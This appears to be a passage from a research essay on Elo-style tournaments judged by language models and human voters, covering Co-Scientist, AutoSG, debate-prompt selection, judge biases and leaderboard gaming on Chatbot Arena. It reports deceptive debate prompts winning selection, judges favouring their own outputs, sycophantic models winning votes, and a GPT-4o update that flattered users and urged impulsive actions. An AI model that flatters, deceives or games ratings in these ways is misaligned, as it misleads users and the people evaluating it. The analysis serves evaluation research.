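The laboratory tests are much more impressive. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several of them killed leukaemia cells at concentrations realistic in patients. Other proposals reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue. In a third case, microbiologists asked the system how certain pieces of DNA come to be in many species of bacteria, which they had already discovered but not yet published. Co-Scientist suggested that the DNA uses the tails of various viruses to reach new hosts, which matched their finding.

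Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) noted that all of this evidence comes from biology, and that most of the hypotheses are straightforward claims that a given drug will work against a given disease. A cell culture experiment can still refute such a claim, however highly a judge rates it.

The experiments test the whole system, and the rating is only one part of it. To test the rating, researchers would need to run the same experiments on a sample of low-rated hypotheses. If six out of ten high-rated drugs worked and six out of ten low-rated drugs did too, the tournament would have contributed nothing to the success. Gottweis and colleagues considered large-scale laboratory testing infeasible. They instead picked areas of unmet medical need and let expert scientists guide the system and decide which experiments to prioritise. Nature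 Asia (2026) likewise describes Co-Scientist as a system that always keeps a scientist in the loop. This is a sensible way to look for a leukaemia drug, but because experts influence what gets tested, a good laboratory result may owe more to their judgment than to the Elo ratings.

### AutoSG: choosing programs without running them

Software is easier to check than a drug. *AutoSG* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs for expensive optimisation, the search for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money. Testing one such program on an antenna design problem, with a limit of 300 simulated designs, can take 75 hours, so testing 11 programs one after another would take more than a month. AutoSG instead uses a language model to judge which program looks better.

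The system first searches the academic literature for a suitable method and writes a program that implements it. It then writes ten refined versions and enters all 11 programs in an Elo tournament. Claude Opus 4.6 does all the work, including the judging. As judge, it is instructed to read the code of two programs, compare their search strategies and look for mistakes, without rewarding longer code or considering speed. The system selects the program with the highest rating.

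The ratings start at 1500, and K depends on how many matches m a program has already played:

K = 32 × (1 + 50/(m + 10))

K is therefore 192 in a program's first match and still about 139 in its sixth. Each program plays at least six matches, and a tournament uses about 35 of the 55 possible pairings. In a sixth match between two equally rated programs, each rating moves by 69 points, so the last few verdicts can determine the order of programs with close ratings.

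Gu and colleagues ran AutoSG three times for each of three kinds of task and then tested the winners. The first test set, BBOB, has 24 mathematical functions with 20 settings to choose and a limit of 300 trials. The second, CEC2013, has 15 functions with 905 to 1,000 settings. The table compares each tournament's winner with the best competing program on the same test set.

| Test set | Best competitor | First winner | Second winner | Third winner |
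|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBOB | HEBO | 21 better, 1 tied, 2 worse | 14 better, 3 tied, 7 worse | 11 better, 4 tied, 9 worse |
| CEC2013 | LSEO-S3 | 9 better, 5 tied, 1 worse | 9 better, 2 tied, 4 worse | 8 better, 5 tied, 2 worse |

AutoSG's three winners had the three best average ranks on both sets. The third kind of task was tuning machine-learning models with only 30 trials. Most programs performed about equally well on public data sets. On private data sets, which the language model could not have seen in training, the winners again took the first three places.

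These measured results are good, but they compare the winners with outside programs. All 11 programs in a tournament descend from a strong published method, so even a winner chosen at random could beat HEBO. A closer comparison is with the unrefined program that the winner came from. In one CEC2013 run, the winner was better than that program on nine functions, tied on two and worse on four. This shows that refinement and selection together helped, though a randomly chosen refined version might have done as well.

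To test the judge separately, Gu and colleagues also ran all the candidates from nine tournaments and checked where each winner ranked by actual performance among the 11 in its tournament. They conclude that the tournament reliably identifies a top-performing program. This is the right test because it allows a comparison with random choice, which would pick the sixth-best program on average. Nine tournaments are enough to show that a judge usually finds one of the better programs, but too few to estimate how often it picks a poor one. The measured ranks are also somewhat noisy because the researchers ran each program only five times.

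Two other results suggest limits to what the judge can detect. When AutoSG repeated the cycle of refinement and judged selection nine more times, the final program was no better than the first winner on any of the 15 functions, and worse on two. Gu and colleagues think the first winner was already close to the best their method allows. The judge may also no longer have been able to tell real improvements from apparent ones, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The second result is in the table. All three BBOB winners came top of their own tournaments, but the first beat HEBO on 21 functions and the third on only 11. The ratings couldn't have shown this difference, because each winner had played only in its own pool.

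### Rewarding persuasion or rewarding truth

AutoSG's designers avoided measured results because obtaining them was expensive. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had an answer key, and in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* they asked whether using it would lead to better results than using a judge's preference.

In each debate, two copies of a language model read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge, also a language model, reads only the debate and chooses one of the two answers. The competitors are prompts that tell a debater how to argue. They belong to seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception, and each family starts with five prompts. In each of 20 generations, the lower-rated half of each family is removed and a language model writes variations on the remaining prompts.

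The researchers ran the process with two different Elo systems. In the persuasion version, two prompts compete. Each argues for both the correct and the incorrect answer, speaking both first and second, and the prompt that the judge favours more strongly overall wins. In the truth version, the two prompts form a team against the question, and the team wins if the judge picks the correct answer. The question's own rating measures its difficulty and rises whenever the judge gets it wrong. Both versions use Elo's formula and the same kind of judge, but only the truth version compares the verdict with an answer key.

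After the last generation, Reedi and colleagues took the 15 highest-rated entries from each version and measured how often the judge found the correct answer, on the training questions and on new ones. The generalisation gap is the judge's accuracy on the training questions minus its accuracy on the new ones. A large positive gap suggests that the prompts carry over poorly to new questions. Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, gives the gaps for three sizes of language model, measured in billions of parameters (B). Each cell below shows the gap in percentage points, first after selection for persuasion and then after selection for truth.

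| Training questions | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

The gap was smaller after selection for persuasion than after selection for truth in 10 of the 12 conditions, by up to 13.9 points. The two exceptions were the 32B model with 100 questions and the 72B model with five.

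A low gap means little by itself, because prompts picked at random would also have no gap on average. Selection for truth uses the answers to the training questions, so we would expect it to do better on those questions than on others. Test accuracy matters more. Reedi reports that persuasion frequently matched or beat truth on test accuracy, even though truth often had the higher training accuracy. This favours judged results, because prompts selected with no reward for correct answers helped the judge find correct answers about as well as prompts selected for doing so.

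Reedi and colleagues' explanation is that a debater has to give reasons and anticipate objections to convince a sceptical judge, and these skills are useful for any story. A simpler explanation is that the truth version has only three questions with two possible answers each, so 20 generations of selection can easily use up the information in the answer key, whereas the persuasion version gets a new result from every pair of opponents. The truth version also rates teams, so a good partner can raise a poor prompt's rating.

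The small question sets also limit the evidence. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 entries, not the questions, so they don't account for the chance of drawing three easy or three hard questions. With 100 questions, the differences shrink to 0.6 points in favor of persuasion for the smallest model, 1.6 in favor of truth for the middle one, and 3.2 in favor of persuasion for the largest. An answer key that covers only a few tasks can evidently be a worse guide than a competent judge, but the experiment gives much less reason to prefer the judge when the key covers many.

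### A strong correlation and an uncertain top

For the 7B model with ten questions, Reedi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.892 between a prompt's persuasion rating and the judge's accuracy on test questions. They take this as a sign that the tournament reliably identifies better prompts. The correlations in Nair and colleagues' prompt tournament were far lower, at about 0.15.

The correlation covers all seven families, including Inept Persuasion, whose prompts are bad on purpose. The researchers reversed the selection for this family, removing its best prompts and generating new ones from its worst. In a run with 100 questions, the family's average rating fell below 300, while the rationality family's rose above 750. Any judge that can recognise hopeless arguments will produce a correlation across such a pool.

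Suppose five inept prompts have an average rating of 250 and lead the judge to the right answer 40% of the time, while 30 serious prompts have an average rating of 700 and an average accuracy of 75%. Within each group, ratings and accuracy are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 60 points and 4 percentage points. The correlation over all 35 prompts is still 0.89. But picking the highest-rated serious prompt would give no better accuracy on average than picking a serious prompt at random.

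These numbers are invented, and the real ratings may well predict accuracy among the serious prompts too, but the overall correlation can't show whether they do. The relevant figure would be the correlation within the top half of the pool, or the accuracy of the top-rated prompt compared with that of the average serious one. The same applies to the GPQA trend, which could come largely from Gemini's ability to reject nonsense. Designers use only the top of the ranking, and selecting for a high rating can favour candidates that the judge overrates.

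The 100-question run shows that this worry is more than theoretical. The rationality prompts, which argued honestly, led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two, when ratings were highest. Accuracy didn't necessarily fall, because a judge can still find the truth when both debaters are trying to deceive it.

### From known answers to unknown ones

A judge that does well on checkable questions has shown that it can recognise the kind of answer people already know. GPQA questions have expert-written answers, and a model that could answer many of them alone has a good chance of recognising a correct one. The same judge can be far worse on other tasks, as Llama 3.3 was on shape identification in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A new hypothesis has to go beyond the literature, so the judge has less to compare it with. Gu and colleagues concede a similar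 limit in AutoSG, which is good at recombining existing methods but may not extend to entirely new ones.

The mistakes also differ. The wrong options in a multiple-choice test are fixed, whereas in an open tournament the system writes the wrong answers itself and keeps rewriting them to win. The errors that survive are therefore the ones its judge fails to notice.

A judge can be equally good at both kinds of question and still give much worse results on open ones, because true hypotheses are rarer there. Suppose the judge always prefers the more convincing of two hypotheses. Suppose also that convincingness is normally distributed, with the same spread for true and false hypotheses but a higher average for true ones, so that a true one beats a false one 80% of the time. With enough matches, the most convincing hypothesis comes first. That hypothesis is true about 96% of the time if 50 of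 100 hypotheses are true, but only about 11% of the time if just one is. More matches don't help, because a false hypothesis is just as convincing in every match. A validation on questions the system usually gets right is close to the first case, and a search for a new drug target may be closer to the second.

An 11% chance is still far better than the 1% from a random choice, and such a ranking would be a useful starting point for a laboratory that can test 20 candidates. The danger is that people read the rating as a probability of being right and trust it as much as they would on the easier test.

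Better evidence would come from questions whose answers exist but which the system cannot access. The microbiologists' unpublished discovery provided such a test, but only in a single case. Researchers can also fix the ratings first and then measure the outcomes. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor, and the route Co-Scientist proposed produced a layered material that shared key structural features with the intended one. A reactor like this could test the ratings as well as the proposals if the researchers also ran some of the routes that lost.

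## Which of the judge's errors end up in the rating?

A judge can decide many matches wrongly and still put the competitors in the right order, as long as its mistakes don't favour anyone in particular. Mistakes that help the same competitors every time stay in the ratings, however many matches are run.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a judge reverses a tenth of its verdicts at random, as a crowd might if some voters clicked the wrong button. A competitor with a true lead of 200 Elo points should win 76% of its matches. With these errors, it wins 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 70.8%, which reduces its measured lead to about 154 points.

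For any true chance of winning p and any share f of reversed verdicts, the observed chance is

p' = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5)

If the judge reverses a tenth of its verdicts (f = 0.1), the better competitor's margin over a 50% win rate shrinks by a fifth. The margin stays positive as long as the judge reverses fewer than half of its verdicts, so the better competitor still comes first in the long run. Large rating gaps shrink most, because nobody can win more than 90% of matches before such a judge, and a 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 382 points. For closely matched competitors, the main effect is that separating them with the same confidence takes about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many matches.

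A real tournament may end too soon for long-run results to hold. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on Chatbot Arena in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. A random vote matches the original half the time, so this reversed only about 5% of the votes, but models with nearly equal ratings can swap places after a very small change.

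### Position bias

Many language models favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Suppose first place adds a bonus c to an answer's log-odds of winning. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, each answer gets the bonus once, and two equally good answers split the verdicts evenly. A better answer still wins more than half the verdicts, but fewer than it would without the bonus. With c = 1, a 200-point Elo lead shrinks to about 161 points.

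Shuffling the order at random has the same effect over many matches. But the bias does not average out if an answer's position depends on which prompt produced it. A program that always listed the newest prompt's answer first would give new prompts a bonus in every match.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges on MT-Bench, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. One position's share of the wins differed from 50% by as little as 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models tended to do better, although GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so getting the same verdict twice is no evidence against position bias.

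Human voters may not favor an answer because of where it appears. Compar:IA is a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined about 137,000 of its votes and found that the two positions won almost equally often, with 49.94% for one of them.

An average can hide contradictions that cancel out, so *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts how often a judge contradicts itself by picking the same position after the two answers are swapped. GPT-5.2 did so for 55.6% of pairs in one data set, and GPT-4o-mini for 78.7% in another. If a designer counts these contradictions as draws, the draws limit how large a rating lead can get. At a rate of 55.6%, a competitor that won all the remaining matches would score 0.444 + 0.278 = 72.2%, a lead of only 166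 points.

The size of the position bias also depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders and gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 4.1 points for the same model.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) gives some reason to worry less. Its judges ranked texts by how easily students could understand them, and the reference order came from teachers' comparisons. Most of the position bias appeared between texts that were close in that order, and a judge's overall rate of contradictions poorly predicted how accurately it ranked the texts. We would expect this from an error that shrinks the gaps between texts without favouring any of them, though the researchers caution that this doesn't make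 the bias harmless.

### A preference that more matches can't remove

Now suppose the judge likes some feature z that isn't part of quality, such as bold headings. Let q_i and q_j be the true qualities of competitors i and j, measured in log-odds, and let b be the strength of the judge's preference. The judge's log-odds of choosing i are then

(q_i − q_j) + b(z_i − z_j)

Rearranging the terms gives

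(q_i + bz_i) − (q_j + bz_j)

This is still the Bradley-Terry model, but with strength q + bz instead of q. The verdicts fit it exactly, so the ratings converge to quality plus the bonus.

For example, let z be 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it, and let b be 0.4. If two answers are equally good, the judge then picks the one with the feature about 60% of the time, which gives it a lasting lead of 0.4 × 173.7, or about 70 Elo points. After 100 matches between them, the standard error of this lead is about 35 points, so the lead could still be luck. After 10,000 matches, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the false lead looks well established. An answer that is 50 points better but lacks the feature ends up rated about 20 points below one that has it.

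Nobody could discover this error from the verdicts alone. Tang, Wang and Jin's test of the Bradley-Terry model would not detect it, because the model is correct in this example. Finding it requires measuring either the feature or the quality separately.

The formula also implies that a preference sometimes does no harm. If all competitors have the same z, the bonus cancels out of every comparison. If half of the judges like a feature and the other half dislike it equally, verdicts on two equally good answers still split evenly, and the disagreement only shrinks the gaps between unequal ones. If z varies among one competitor's answers, that competitor's rating includes roughly the average bonus.

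### Estimating b from votes

Chatbot Arena has a method called style control that estimates b for several features at once. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it when that research group ran the site. The method adds the features to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ(z_A − z_B)

Here β is a model's strength after the adjustment, and γ is the estimate of b, with a separate γ for each feature. LMSYS measured answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the two answers' total, so that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

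The regression relies on style differences between answers by the same model to separate that model's strength from its style. If every model always wrote at its own fixed length, the regression could not separate the two, because adding tz to each model's β and subtracting t from γ would leave all predictions unchanged.

Length had by far the largest effect. Its γ of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer, relative to its opponent, had an advantage of about 43 Elo points. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

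Zilinskas and colleagues applied a similar method to Compar:IA and added more features, including vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 tokens. The table shows both sets of results, converted to Elo points for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Compar:IA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 14 |
| Lists | 5 | 3 |
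| Headers | 4 | 11 |
| Bold text | 3 | 18 |
| Vocabulary variety | Not measured | 27 |

The two studies scale the differences differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. The features also overlap, since long answers tend to contain more formatting. Length had the largest coefficient on Compar:IA too, until the researchers added measures of language.

Style is only part of what people vote on. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena's voters favour well-formatted and verbose answers, but also factually correct ones. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings of AI answers. But which model wrote the answer and where it appeared already explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all the measured features raised this only to 25.6%.

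Style control can correct only for features that someone has measured. If voters also like an unmeasured feature w with strength c, the adjusted rating still contains cw. For example, the first version of Arena's style control ignored emoji and emotional tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added both, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones. With these added controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

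Style control can also remove too much. Suppose answers that are one standard deviation longer explain more and so deserve 30 extra Elo points, but voters give them an undeserved 13 on top. The regression would estimate the effect of length at 43 points and subtract all of it. LMSYS acknowledged that length and quality may go together and said it hoped to run randomised trials. A trial that lengthened answers without adding anything useful could isolate the undeserved part.

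Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for their full set of controls moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems right, because an adjusted rating estimates which model would win if both answers had the same measured style, and that model may not have given the better answer.

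### Agreement with the user

Neither version of style control measures whether an answer agrees with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in 12,759 Chatbot Arena votes. The winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 62 Elo points.

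A good answer should agree with a user who is right, so much of this gap isn't an error. The gap was 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims. The 23.4-point gap for invalid claims about morality or relationships is more worrying. Even that gap may partly reflect other differences between the answers, because the researchers analysed existing votes and did not vary agreement themselves.

The preference also depends on who is judging and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined Community Alignment, a data set for studying diverse values, with annotators from five countries. The overall gap was only 1.5 points, and on invalid moral claims it was −2.3, so annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answers. Agreeing with a mistaken user would therefore help a model's Elo rating more in Chatbot Arena than it would if these annotators were the judges.

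Experiments make it more plausible that people prefer an AI because it agrees with them. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic AI, which validated them unconditionally, 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

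People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Their choice may have been right for them if they wanted company. Their preference becomes a judge bias when a developer uses such choices to rate the quality of advice.

### Length and authorship in language-model judges

The evidence on whether language models favour long answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, which they contrast with the strong effects reported in 2023. These correlations are surprisingly low, because chance alone would typically produce values of 0.01 to 0.02 with the 2,391 comparisons in MT-Bench, and a judge that rewards complete answers should favour longer ones at least slightly. Settling the question would take a replication.

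*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this more directly with pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference, two Gemini models and a Llama model scored between +0.24 and +0.44 in favour of the longer version. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. So b can differ in sign as well as size between judges, and changing the judge may reverse which prompts benefit. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, all the judges usually chose the complete one.

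Using a language model instead of people as the judge can strengthen a preference. On a data set with both kinds of annotator, *Feedback Forensics* found that language models favoured the same traits as people did, but more strongly.

Judges may also favour text from their own model. In the formula, z is then 1 for the judge's own model and 0 for every other. This is difficult to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highly simply because they are good, and researchers have tried several ways to separate the two:

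- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, has several models rank the same answers. It subtracts the rank an answer gets from its own model from the average rank it gets from the others. If the others put an answer third on average and its own model puts it first, the bias is two places. Quality cancels out because everyone ranks the same text.
- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores that a judge gives its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for their true quality.
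- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) deals with hard questions, where a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. The study compares this with how often the judge chooses an equally poor answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

Using a different model from the same company as the judge may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that adjusted for quality and still found that judges favored their own model family.

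Self-preference can't explain which prompt wins in Nair and colleagues' tournament, because the same language model writes both answers and z is therefore the same for each. Self-preference matters more in Co-Scientist's tournament, where Gemini judged Gemini's hypotheses against those of human experts. Some of Co-Scientist's lead over the experts could come from self-preference.

### A language model in place of the voters

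In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) measured how far ratings move when a language model replaces human voters. Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, scored both answers from 0 to 10 in 2,000 Chatbot Arena battles involving 20 models. They turned each pair of scores into a fractional win, with a one-point lead worth 0.57 of a win, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. On average, a model's rating differed by 54 points from its rating based on human votes.

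The 54-point figure combines several kinds of error that the experiment doesn't separate, so it is not an estimate of judge bias. If all the battles were among the 20 models, each model played about 200, which gives its rating a standard error of about 25 points. Luck alone could then produce an average difference of roughly 20 to 30 points. Some of the rest may come from converting scores into fractional wins, which can stretch or shrink all the rating gaps without changing the models' order. The remainder would be lasting differences in taste between Gemma and the voters.

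The human ratings already contain the voters' own preferences for length and agreement, so a comparison with them doesn't measure distance from the truth either. Individual votes are also hard to predict. Lushtaku and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemma's kappa with the voters was 0.17, and the researchers' own was only 0.2 when they judged 200 battles by hand.

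Lushtaku and colleagues consider the approximation useful for developers who can't afford a live arena. It can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but an average error of 54 points would scramble the order of the closely matched models near the top of Arena's ranking.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader of a ranking. Checking every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

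Both votes recorded losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence for the same reason as in Elo's update, where the correction grows with the gap between the actual score S and the expected score E. Two votes still move a rating very little, so the two leaders must have been almost tied. For a model with 5,000 matches, removing two losses in matches it had a 90% chance of winning would add about 0.3 points.

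Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". If so, these were random mistakes, which more votes would average out. Removing votes at random affected the ranking much less than removing the most influential ones. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials.

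Arena also publishes rankings that treat models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Removing 29 votes was enough to change the top group in that version. MT-Bench was more robust, since changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgments. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert annotators and carefully written questions may explain the difference.

Rankings can be fragile in this way even without judges. In a set of 109,892 professional basketball games, where the score decides the winner, removing 17 games changed the top-rated team. Rankings based on language-model verdicts were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human votes.

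A ranking can pass this test and still be wrong. In the earlier example with b = 0.4, one of two equally good answers would win about 6,000 of 10,000 matches. Its false lead would disappear only if nearly 2,000 of those wins were removed.

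## What happens when the rating becomes the target?

A judge's preference for long answers or flattery distorts a ranking by a limited amount as long as nobody responds to it. Once developers choose or train their systems by rating, they also select for length and flattery, which can account for a growing share of the rating. Over-optimisation begins when the rating keeps rising but the quality it was meant to measure has stopped rising or begun to fall.

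### The best of 27 versions

Suppose a developer builds 27 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest rating. The versions differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 50 Elo points. They also differ in some feature that voters like but that isn't part of quality, and the bonus for it has a standard deviation of 50 points too. If the two vary independently, the ratings have a standard deviation of

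√(50² + 50²) = 70.7

The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating is about 141 points above the average version's. Quality and the bonus vary equally, so each accounts for half of that lead, or about 71 points.

In general, quality accounts for s_q² / (s_q² + s_b²) of the lead, where s_q is the spread of quality and s_b is the spread of the bonus. The bonus often has the larger spread, because a developer can change a chatbot's tone in an afternoon but needs longer to make it better at medicine. The table keeps s_q at 50 points and varies s_b.

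| Spread of the bonus | Winner's lead in rating | Quality | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 141 | 71 | 71 |
| 100 | 223 | 45 | 179 |
| 150 | 316 | 32 | 284 |

From the first row to the last, the winner's rating lead more than triples while its quality lead falls by two thirds. The developer sees only the rating, so the last row looks like the best outcome.

These spreads are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. Treating quality and the bonus as independent is also an assumption, and a generous one, because it guarantees that choosing by rating raises quality on average, though less than choosing by quality would. But the two may be negatively correlated, since flattery can replace correction and padding can make the answer harder to find. In the third row, a correlation of −0.5 would make the winner no better on average than a version picked at random,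 and a stronger negative correlation would make it worse.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which counted 27 unreleased Meta models playing anonymously on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the first three months of the year. Developers could test many versions this way without publishing all the scores. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how Meta chose among its versions or how much it gained.

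The researchers tried the method themselves on a small scale. Two entries of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1069 and 1052, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, this gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the true gap could be much smaller than 38 points. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

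Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures are inconsistent with each other. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The first gain would require a spread of about 65 points between versions, and the second a spread of about 27.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on an arbitrary spread. The objection is correct and applies equally to the table above. LMArena puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the part of the gain that comes from luck. After 3,000 matches, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would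 be rated about 14 points too high.

LMArena's calculation doesn't cover differences in how well the versions please voters, since new votes would confirm those. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is right if "best" means the model people vote for. If voters' taste differs from quality, some of what LMArena calls improvement is the bonus for pleasing voters. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. New votes would correct a score inflated by luck, but not one inflated by pleasing voters.

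A reward model that replaces human voters, such as Arena's later AutoEval, could make each test cheaper, so a developer with access to one could compare hundreds of versions.

### Training on the Arena's questions

Developers also learn from visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%. Old questions are useful because some come up again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

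LMArena and its critics nearly agree on open models' total share, and differ more on access to testing. LMArena says its critics put the share at 8.8%, when the official figure is 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with published weights, a total of 38.6%. On access, Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions, while LMArena says its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could do so.

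To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the opponent. For comparison, they also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with fixed correct answers.

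| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, or about 204 Elo points against this opponent, but knowledge did not improve. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, in which the model adapted to the Arena rather than to language tasks in general.

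LMArena fairly objects that the test used a language model as the judge instead of human voters, so it can't show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena itself. MMLU is also a narrow check, because someone who practises writing helpful answers to programming questions wouldn't expect to learn more history. The model may have become better at the kind of request that Arena visitors make. But the experiment does establish that a developer can greatly raise a judged win rate in a short training run without any gain in knowledge, so a reader can't tell from the win rate alone which kind of progress a model has made.

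### A chatbot tuned for votes

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (announcement reposted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta had released a different one. When LMArena added the released model, it ranked 32nd, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports.

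In a statement that Willison also quotes, LMArena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's matches. When Arena later added sentiment controls to its ranking, the experimental version moved down, so part of its success came from tone.

The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often have very close scores, so a gap of thirty places may be smaller than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models the group tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index doesn't cover the experimental version, which might have been more pleasant to talk to and just as knowledgeable. The case shows how far tuning for votes can move a model up the ranking. It doesn't show whether the tuning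 made the model worse in other ways, because others could not test the version that won the votes.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI, by contrast, released the version that people liked. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

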